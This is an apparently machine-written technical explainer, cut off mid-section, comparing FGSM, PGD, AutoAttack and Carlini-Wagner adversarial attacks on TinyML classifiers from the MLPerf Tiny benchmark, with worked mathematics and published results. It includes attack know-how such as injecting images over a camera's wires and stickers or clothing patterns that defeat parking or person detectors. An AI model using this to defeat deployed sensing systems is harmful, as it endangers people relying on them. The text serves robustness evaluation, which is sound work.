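# Adversarial attacks on TinyML models: FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner compared in strength and detectability

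## Small networks on microcontrollers and what an attack on them is

An adversarial attack on a TinyML model makes a slight, computed change to sensor data so that the model gives the wrong answer. TinyML means running small, trained neural networks on microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside doorbells, parking monitors and factory sensors. These typically run on milliwatts of power and have hundreds of kilobytes of memory. Most of the attacks come from research on larger networks, including three standard ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the whole input in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that still causes an error. The three differ in how much they reduce accuracy and how easily a detector can identify the altered inputs.

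Little has been published on TinyML security. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, and nine on security. Many of the nine were about using TinyML to protect something else.

### The chip and the numbers inside it

A microcontroller combines a processor, working memory (RAM) and permanent storage (flash) on one chip. Flash holds the program and the network's weights, while RAM holds whatever the chip is computing. The processor usually has a single core. Costa and Pinto (2024) point out in *David and Goliath* that it also usually lacks a memory management unit, so it cannot run Linux or any other Unix-like system.

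Microcontrollers run at about 40 to 400 MHz, according to *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025). *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) describes a typical chip as having 128 kB of RAM and 1 MB of flash, compared with perhaps 4 GB and 64 GB on a mobile phone. It also reports that a common mid-range microcontroller costs 5 to 10 dollars and can run on a coin-cell battery for months or longer. Some definitions of TinyML cover only devices that draw up to one milliwatt, while MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the field's main benchmark, includes devices that draw up to 50.

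Networks for such chips typically have fewer than a million parameters. There are exceptions. Killian (2026) reported in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller* that a developer ran a far larger model by keeping a big table in 16 MB of flash. Attack studies have used only the smaller networks.

Engineers make a network fit by choosing an architecture with few weights and storing each weight in fewer bits. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each. Int-8 quantization converts the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer, to 8-bit integers, which take one byte each. A speech network with 38,600 parameters needs about 154 kB for its weights in floating point and about 39 kB in int-8. The saving in energy is larger. Abushahla and colleagues put an int-8 multiplication at roughly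 a twentieth of the energy of a floating-point one.

An integer on its own has no units, so each group of integers comes with a rule for turning it back into real numbers. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the software formerly called TensorFlow Lite, gives the rule as:

real value = scale × (integer − zero point)

The scale is the size of one integer step, and the zero point is the integer that represents a real zero. Zero must map exactly to an integer because networks often pad the edges of an image with zeros. This requirement dates back to *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017). Weights use the integers from −127 to 127, with the zero point fixed at 0. Activations use −128 to 127, and their zero point can be any integer in that range.

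The last layer of a classifier outputs probabilities, and Google fixes its scale at 1/256 and its zero point at −128. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 256 − 128 = 102.4, which the chip rounds to 102. Converting 102 back gives (102 + 128) / 256, or about 0.898. Every probability between about 0.8965 and 0.9004 is stored as 102, so a small enough change earlier in the network can leave the stored output unchanged.

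### The MLPerf Tiny networks

Many attack studies take their targets from MLPerf Tiny, MLCommons' benchmark suite for this class of hardware. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi et al., 2021) introduced the suite with four tasks, each with a public dataset, a small trained reference network and a minimum quality that an entry must reach.

| Task | Dataset and input | Reference network | Model size | Quality target |
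|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour images | ResNet-8 | 96 KB | 85% accuracy |
| Visual wake words | Visual Wake Words, 96×96 images | MobileNetV1 0.25 | 325 KB | 80% accuracy |
| Keyword spotting | Speech Commands, 49×10 sound features | DS-CNN | 52.5 KB | 90% accuracy |
| Anomaly detection | ToyADMOS toy-car sounds, 5×128 sound features | Autoencoder | 270 KB | 0.85 AUC |

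CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ResNet-8 is a small residual network, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer. The visual wake words task is to detect whether a person is in the picture, as a smart doorbell would. The 0.25 in the name of its MobileNet means that the network keeps a quarter of the usual channels. The keyword network sorts a second of sound into twelve classes: ten words, silence and "unknown". DS-CNN stands for depthwise separable convolutional neural network, which filters each channel separately and then mixes the results. This takes less computation than doing both at once.

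Unlike the other networks, the autoencoder compresses 640 numbers describing a sound into eight and tries to rebuild the original. A bad reconstruction suggests a faulty machine. Because the autoencoder has no classes, its performance target is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sound scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. Attacks that push an input from one class to another need a different objective for this network.

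Version 1.3 of MLPerf Tiny added a fifth task, detecting a wake word in a continuous stream of sound. MLCommons (2025) announced the version on September 17, 2025, with 70 results from four submitters. The new network is a one-dimensional DS-CNN. The test recording lasts 20 minutes and contains the word "Marvin" 50 times among music, speech and traffic. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the network may raise at most eight false alarms and miss the word at most eight times. No later round appears to have followed, since MLCommons' *MLPerf Tiny* page still gave September 17, 2025 as the results date when it was advertising a meeting for February 2026.

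All of these versions measure speed, energy and accuracy on clean data, but none measures robustness. A network could get every prediction wrong under attack without affecting its results. In the closed division, everyone must run the same network so that the hardware is comparable, and submitters may quantize the reference model but may not retrain it. A vendor who retrained the network on attacked inputs to make it more robust would have to enter the open division.

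Attack researchers use the suite anyway. Costa and Pinto explain that the networks in commercial products are proprietary, and the MLPerf Tiny models are open stand-ins that industry helped choose. Anyone can download the same weights and check a result. Costa and Pinto used only the image tasks, because readers can see what an attack has done to a picture, and added a third dataset of diseased coffee plants because two seemed too few.

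Two papers that report on "the MLPerf Tiny model" may still have attacked different networks, and that alone could explain a gap of a few percentage points between their results. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), a study of detecting attacks from a chip's power consumption, describes its CIFAR-10 network as a ResNet-20 from the suite, but the suite uses a ResNet-8. Costa and Pinto list a DS-CNN for visual wake words where the suite has a MobileNet. That may only be a loose name, since MobileNets also use depthwise separable convolutions.

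### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for a clean input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and F(x) for the class that the network assigns to it. An adversarial example is a second input

x′ = x + δ

where the perturbation δ is small and F(x′) is wrong. The smallness matters. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would also change the answer, and nobody would call that a failure of the network.

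A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The final layer turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest of the others, so the input is misclassified whenever the margin is below zero. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.8. If a perturbation lowers the cat logit by 0.5 and raises the dog logit by 0.4, the margin drops to −0.1 and the network classifies the photograph as a dog.

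An attacker can find such a perturbation efficiently by computing gradients, as training does. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. A training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A positive number means that raising that value would raise the loss. Thousands of tiny changes, each in the direction that raises the loss, can add up to a large change in the margin.

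FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all need this gradient. Rounding in an int8 network prevents attackers from computing it exactly, so they compute it on a floating-point substitute network instead.

How small is small? Researchers measure a perturbation with a norm, and the choice of norm decides which changes count as slight:

- L0 is the number of input values that change at all.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square every individual change, add them up and take the square root.
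- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

A claim that one attack needs a smaller perturbation than another means little unless the norm is specified. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives a perturbation with an L0 norm of 3,072, an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L∞ norm of about 0.031. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation for which all three norms equal 1. The second perturbation is smaller by L0 and L2 but about 32 times larger by L∞.

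An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed in the stated norm. An L∞ budget of 8/255 is common for images, on the assumption that people do not notice a change of eight brightness levels out of 255. Unlike an L2 budget, an L∞ budget can in principle be reused for images of a different size. Shifting every value of a 96×96 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 5.2, three times the norm of the same shift on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image.

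### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack tries to make a network choose a particular wrong class, such as classifying a spoken "stop" as "go". An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class will do. Costa and Pinto ran only untargeted attacks, arguing that these test a network's robustness more broadly. For visual wake words, the two types of attack are the same because the only classes are "person" and "no person", so each image has only one wrong class.

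Attackers also differ in what they can see. Costa and Pinto use three levels:

- A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and for a quantized network also the scales and zero points.
- A grey-box attacker can submit inputs and read the probability of each class.
- A black-box attacker can submit inputs but sees only the final decision.

The three standard attacks are white-box attacks because they need gradients. An attacker without the weights can still use them through a surrogate model, a separate network that imitates the target. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) assume this weaker position in *Breaking TinyML*. Their attacker has a collection of suitable unlabelled images and knows that the target uses 8-bit integers, but sees only the device's decisions. The attacker feeds the images to the device, records each decision and trains a surrogate on the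 pairs. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate and uses the resulting adversarial images against the device, a step known as transfer. Transfer works to the extent that the boundaries between classes are in similar places in both networks.

Paul and Zuzak call their method black-box to describe the defender's access to the model, not the attacker's. In their scenario, a customer has bought a device containing a sealed, licensed model and wants to know when someone is attacking it. The attacker may be the model's owner, who has access to all its weights.

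### Getting the altered input to the device

The attacker computes the adversarial example on an ordinary computer, with as much memory and time as the method needs, and then has to present it to the network on the microcontroller. So even an attack such as Carlini-Wagner, which takes far more computation than FGSM, puts no extra load on the microcontroller.

Digital delivery puts the altered numbers straight into the device. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues assume an attacker with temporary physical access who bypasses the camera and sends signals over the wires that normally connect it to the chip. In their test rig, a second microcontroller replaces the sensor, injects images and reads the result from an output pin. Paul and Zuzak assume instead that the attacker works only in software.

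In a physical attack, the attacker changes what the sensor records, for example with a sticker on a licence plate that hides a car from a parking monitor or a printed pattern on clothing that defeats a person detector. Huckelberry and colleagues give both examples and stress that one such object works repeatedly on every device with the same model. The object must also work despite camera noise and changes in angle, lighting and distance. Audio attacks face a further difficulty because the keyword network receives 490 precomputed features, so an attacker who has perturbed those features must still find a sound that produces them.

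Costa and Pinto note that digital attacks dominate the literature, and most results on TinyML models come from such attacks. Their practical importance is debatable, because someone who controls the wire between a doorbell's camera and its chip could send a picture of an empty porch instead of a subtly perturbed image. A subtle perturbation is useful when a person or a second system also checks the image, or when the altered file has to pass as an ordinary one. In a 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues rated adversarial examples a medium threat to TinyML devices, 4.2 on a ten-point industry scale, assuming physical access and a difficult attack.

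Digital tests are still useful for measuring the network itself, because the perturbation reaches it exactly as computed, apart from rounding. An attacker who had to deliver the same small perturbation through a camera lens would probably do worse.

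## FGSM and PGD: the most damage within a fixed budget

An attacker using FGSM or PGD sets a budget ε, usually in the L∞ norm, then looks for the change within it that raises the model's loss most. The loss is normally the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 2.30. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, while PGD may compute it thousands of times. Depending on the network, the extra computation can make the attack much stronger or hardly change it.

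### One step along the sign of the gradient

For a CIFAR-10 image, the inputs that an L∞ budget allows form a box in 3,072 dimensions with the clean image at its centre. Finding the point in the box with the highest loss is hard because a network's loss is a complicated function of its input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with a straight-line approximation, which makes the problem easy. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the clean input x. For a small perturbation δ,

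L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term contains only one input value, so the attacker can maximize the terms separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where gᵢ is negative, it is −ε. Either way, the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

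For an input with three values, a loss gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and a budget of ε = 0.1, FGSM gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted rise in loss of 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. The third value has a fifth of the effect of the first but moves just as far, because an L∞ budget limits each value's change separately. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient itself and the predicted rise in loss is ε times the gradient's L2 norm.

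For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds exactly the worst perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy demonstrated this with logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values and converts the total to a probability. Their model misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s, and 99% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

The method also worked on nonlinear networks. With the same budget, a network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The perturbations are large compared with the usual 8/255, but handwritten digits remain readable because they are almost pure black and white.

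### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose that each of the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.01 in size and the budget is 8/255. Changing one colour value can raise the loss by at most about 0.0003, but changing all of them together can raise it by about 0.96, which is enough to cut the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.34.

Random noise of the same size does far less damage. If every value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, about half the moves raise the loss and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical net change is proportional to the square root of the number of values. In this example it is about 0.017, so the FGSM perturbation has 55 times the effect. The same calculation gives a factor of 22 for the 490 features of the MLPerf Tiny keyword network and 166 for a 96×96 colour image.

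Networks with larger inputs tend to be more vulnerable to L∞ perturbations of the same size ε. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a single linear layer with n inputs and weights of average size m, where a perturbation can shift the output by εmn. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m shrinks as n grows, because engineers normally start training with weights of a size proportional to 1/√n, so the shift grows in proportion to √n. They proved this for many kinds of network before training, and in their experiments the pattern persisted after training, though stronger regularization weakened it. A visual wake words image has nine times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this rule its network would be about three times as sensitive at the same ε. Image size may therefore explain some of the difference in accuracy between two MLPerf Tiny networks under attack.

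Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation is disputed. Many networks are made up of exactly linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more of these pieces than a path in a random direction. If the theory requires the clean and attacked images to lie on the same piece, it is wrong. But a network's output can stay close to linear along a path that crosses many pieces, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear approximation predicted most of the damage in practice. FGSM needs even less linearity than that, because it works as long as most of the important gradient signs stay the same over a distance of ε.

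### Where a single step fails

Consider a two-class network and a perturbation that consists of a single number δ. Suppose that the margin is

m(δ) = 0.3 − 20δ + 250δ²

and the budget is 0.08. With two classes, a lower margin always means a higher loss, so the attacker wants to push m below zero. At δ = 0 the slope is −20, and FGSM therefore moves δ in the positive direction by the full budget. The straight-line approximation predicts a margin of 0.3 − 20 × 0.08 = −1.3, an easy success. The actual margin at 0.08 is 0.3 − 1.6 + 1.6 = 0.3, exactly what it was before the attack.

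The network makes a mistake whenever δ is between 0.02 and 0.06, and FGSM has stepped past that interval. With a smaller budget of 0.05, it would have succeeded with a margin of −0.075. So if a network's accuracy under FGSM rises as the budget grows, the attack is probably overshooting, and the rise is not evidence that the network is robust.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a milder version of this on 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy of a large image classifier with a budget of only 2 brightness levels out of 255. Raising the budget to 32 levels lowered accuracy hardly any further. Accuracy approached zero only at 128 levels, where people could not recognize the pictures either.

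### PGD: small steps that stay in the box

PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes, so it can change direction when the loss surface bends. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. With an L∞ budget ε and a step size α, the attacker does the following:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every input value.
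2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from its clean value to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values outside the valid pixel range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point if the budget for computation allows, and keep any result that the network gets wrong.

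If a pixel's clean value is 0.50 and ε is 0.03, its perturbed value must stay between 0.47 and 0.53. A step of 0.02 from 0.52 would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

In the one-variable example, PGD starts from the clean input with α = 0.02. The first step reaches δ = 0.02, where the margin is zero and the slope is −10. The second step reaches δ = 0.04, where the margin is −0.1 and the network misclassifies the input. The slope there is zero, so PGD stops at the lowest point of the curve, having used half its budget.

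A random start can give a slightly different result. From δ = 0.05, PGD alternates between 0.03 and 0.05. The margin is −0.075 at both points, so the attack succeeds without reaching the minimum. But with α = 0.08 and a clean start, it would alternate between 0 and 0.08 and never succeed, however many iterations it ran.

Strictly speaking, a run that starts from the clean input rather than a random point is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced a year before PGD. Its steps and clipping are the same as PGD's under an L∞ budget. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per iteration, and their rule for the number of iterations gives ten for a budget of 8. The random start matters when the gradient at the clean input is zero or misleading, because each PGD restart begins at a new point while the basic iterative method always begins at the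 clean input.

Software and papers often use these names inconsistently. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a widely used library of attacks, treats the basic iterative method as PGD without the random start. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives the FGSM formula without the sign function, which would make it a different attack. To compare two "PGD" results, a reader needs each one's budget, step size, number of steps, number of restarts and kind of start.

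### What the extra gradients buy

FGSM takes one gradient evaluation per image, meaning one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD takes one evaluation per step in each run, so 40 steps from each of 20 starting points require 800 evaluations. Mądry and colleagues published the results below for two networks they had trained to resist PGD, a defence that a later section covers. The budget was 0.3 for the handwritten-digit (MNIST) network and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 network.

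| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% | – |

Using 20 gradients instead of one lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by another ten percentage points, but even 2,000 gradients lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by only six more. These figures date from 2017, and stronger attacks have since lowered both networks' accuracy a little further.

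PGD may do little more damage than FGSM to a network without a defence. When Mądry and colleagues trained the MNIST network normally, FGSM alone cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested a TinyML-sized network that sorts small greyscale images of clothing into ten classes. Judging by its layer sizes, it has about 50,000 parameters. PGD with a budget of 0.1, 20 steps and three restarts cut its accuracy on 10,000 images from 91.6% to zero. When Durgule recorded individual attacks step by step, most of the successes came right after the first step, which was a quarter of the budget.

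That budget is about three times the usual 8/255, and the attacks can differ more under tighter budgets. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' undefended classifier did worse under the basic iterative method than under FGSM at every budget below 48 brightness levels. A later section covers the size of the gap on the MLPerf Tiny networks.

### Does surviving PGD mean surviving every gradient attack?

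Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They allowed that such points might exist in isolation, but thought gradient methods would rarely find them.

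Other papers repeated the idea with fewer reservations. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) states that models robust to PGD should be robust to all gradient-based attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still presents PGD as a universal gradient-based attack that can find the worst perturbation within the budget.

A network can withstand PGD with one set of parameters and fail against PGD with another. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested an MNIST network trained with a penalty on large logits. It kept 70.6% accuracy under the usual 40 small steps. Using 200 much larger steps lowered accuracy to 39.0%, and adding 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%, using up to two million gradients per image instead of 40. The penalty had created local peaks in the loss surface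 where PGD got stuck. The same changes to the attack lowered accuracy much less, from 95.2% to 88.0%, on a network that Mosbach and colleagues had trained on PGD examples.

The effect of changing the loss is harder to reconcile with the conjecture than the previous case, where PGD eventually succeeded. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 model with an improved version of PGD. The model kept 89.48% accuracy when they maximized the cross-entropy and 0% when they maximized a different function of the logits. Both attacks used only gradients. Narrowing the conjecture to gradients of the cross-entropy would make it of little use to someone defending a model, because the attacker chooses the loss.

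Rounding can explain how the cross-entropy fails so badly. With two classes, its gradient is

−(1 − p) × (gradient of the margin)

where p is the true class's probability. If the margin is 120, then 1 − p is about 10⁻⁵², which is smaller than the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating point can hold. The computer stores zero, the sign of zero is zero, and PGD does not move. The network may still have an adversarial example nearby. This is one form of gradient masking, in which useless gradients make a vulnerable model look robust.

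Dividing all the logits by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the margin to 12 and makes 1 − p about 6 × 10⁻⁶. That is enough for PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Croce and Hein tried this on another CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was initially zero, and PGD achieved almost nothing. The same attack worked much better after they scaled down the logits.

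Gradients can vanish in ordinary small networks too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The smallest convolutional network had 28,818 parameters, and none of the networks had a defence. PGD and two of its variants failed on the convolutional networks, and on some images they failed even with no limit on the perturbation. This cannot be real robustness, since an attacker with no limit could replace a filled bubble with an empty one. Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to gradients that the computer had rounded to zero. Visual wake words is also a two-class image task, so anyone who measures high accuracy under PGD there should check for zero gradients before calling the network robust.

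A weaker version of the conjecture has held up better. If a network trained on PGD examples has usable gradients, stronger attacks tend to lower its accuracy by a few more percentage points but leave most of its robustness intact.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a robustness test would not depend on how well the tester had tuned PGD. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

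Two of the four use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a 100-iteration run, these are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step if the best loss has not improved and the step size did not change at the last check. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Each move also carries over part of the previous one, which smooths the path.

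In the one-variable example, plain PGD with a step of 0.08 bounced between 0 and 0.08 without success. Halving the step to 0.04 and resuming from the clean input would take it straight to the minimum.

Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy in one of the two APGD attacks. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(margin) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For a cat photograph with logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.3 for "dog" and 1.1 for the next class, the DLR loss is −0.8/3.0, or about −0.27. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 gives the same value, so overconfidence doesn't flatten this loss as it does the cross-entropy. The loss becomes positive once the network misclassifies the image.

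The four attacks are:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 iterations towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also for 100 iterations towards each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so masking does not stop it.

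Running the whole set of attacks on one image takes 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further forward passes, compared with 20 gradient iterations for a typical PGD test. That would be a lot of computation for large models, but not for networks as small as those in MLPerf Tiny.

The new loss seems to matter more than the new step rule. Croce and Hein averaged accuracy under attack over 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best of their ordinary PGD settings and 54.00% under APGD. With the new DLR loss, it was 50.47% under ordinary PGD and 48.53% under APGD.

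Under the full AutoAttack, 48 of 49 models from published defences had lower accuracy than their original papers reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The gap can be larger even for a network trained on attacked images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same CIFAR-10 training method. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

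Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can still miss a weak defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a CIFAR-10 model that adds random noise to its input and combines predictions from several layers. On 100 test images, the model kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. They then replaced the combining step, which had masked the gradients, with a simple average while computing the attack. They also averaged gradients over many random draws of the noise and tuned the attack further. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to 11.3%.

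The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of attack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks, giving each the same number of forward and backward passes. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result achieved by any attack. APGD was among the leaders, with 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

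AutoAttack also needs changes before it can test the visual wake words network. The DLR loss uses the third-highest logit, and its targeted version also uses the fourth, but this network has only two logits. Mahmood and colleagues faced the same problem with their ballots and rewrote the loss for two classes. They describe the result as an untargeted version of the loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

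## Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works, and how the three patterns differ

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, whereas PGD looks for the perturbation that causes the largest error within a fixed size limit, or budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on their comparison of 102 attacks, calls the first kind minimum-norm and the second fixed-budget. For each image, PGD shows only whether the attack succeeded at the chosen budget, while Carlini-Wagner gives the size of the change it needed. From these sizes, an evaluator can work out the network's accuracy at any budget by counting the test images that need a larger change.

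Because Carlini-Wagner has no limit on perturbation size, accuracy under it should be close to zero even for a robust network, although a robust network takes larger perturbations to fool. The same network could therefore have 0% accuracy under Carlini-Wagner and 45.8% under PGD.

### The objective

Ideally, the attacker would find the smallest δ for which the network misclassifies x + δ and every pixel value stays valid. Gradient descent cannot work with the first condition directly, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the predicted class as it was and so gives no direction to move in. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the condition with a penalty:

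minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the square of the perturbation's L2 norm. The constant c sets how much misclassification matters compared with size. The penalty f is a margin loss:

f(x′) = max(margin at x′, −κ)

The confidence setting κ (kappa) is zero by default. For the cat photograph with logits of 4.1 for "cat" and 3.3 for "dog", f starts at 0.8. It falls to zero when another class catches up with "cat" and stays there if that class pulls ahead. While f is zero, the algorithm only minimizes the distance from the original image, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out. If the perturbation shrinks too far, the image is classified as "cat" again, f becomes positive, and the next steps push the image back across the decision boundary. The attacker keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

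This is the untargeted form. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks, which use the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit as the margin. They thought an untargeted attack took less computation than attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result, but was often less accurate.

They chose this f from seven candidates after trying each on 1,000 handwritten-digit cases. With random target classes, the formula always succeeded when applied to logits, but succeeded in only 44% to 74% of cases when applied to probabilities, depending on how they enforced the pixel limits. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with larger perturbations.

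Losses based on probabilities are hard to optimize because probabilities barely change near a confidently classified image. For one such loss, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search would be about 500,000 times too large by the end. Logits change almost linearly along the path between the two images, so a single c can work throughout. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) admitted to errors in two of the original paper's equations, but the attack uses neither equation.

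### Keeping pixel values valid

A pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. PGD clips any value that leaves this range. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each new pixel value as

x + δ = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

and searched over u, which can be any number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. Setting u to 0 gives 0.5, setting it to 1 gives about 0.88, and setting it to 3 gives about 0.998.

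Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping for two reasons. Clipping after each step can disrupt optimizers that carry over part of the previous move. With clipping inside the objective, a value that goes past the limit has zero gradient and can get stuck there. Tanh let them use Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each value. Adam found solutions of the same quality as plain gradient descent, but much faster.

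The substitution matters less than most descriptions of the attack suggest. With the chosen loss, clipping after each step gave perturbations of about the same size. Carlini later estimated that each refinement of this kind improved the attack by about 5%, and called the attack too complicated.

### Finding c, and what goes wrong when it is fixed

A linear model with three input values shows what c does. Suppose that its margin is

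margin = 0.42 + 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃

so the weights are (4, −2, 1) and the clean input has a margin of 0.42. With κ = 0 and a small c, the objective is lowest at

δ = −(c/2) × (4, −2, 1)

where the margin is 0.42 − 10.5c. This reaches zero only at c = 0.04. At c = 0.01, the attack settles at a margin of 0.315 and fails, however long it runs. From c = 0.04 upwards, the best point is always (−0.08, 0.04, −0.02), exactly on the boundary.

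The threshold depends on the input. An image with twice the margin would need c = 0.08, so a value barely large enough for one image can be too small for another.

In this model, a large fixed c would do no harm if the attacker could find the exact minimum, but gradient descent moves in steps and can overshoot the boundary. With a step size of 0.01 and c = 0.05, plain gradient descent crosses the boundary after 80 steps, and the perturbation is only 0.2% longer than necessary. With c = 10, the first step is five times too long. Each later step shrinks the perturbation by 2%, so after ten iterations it is still about four times too long.

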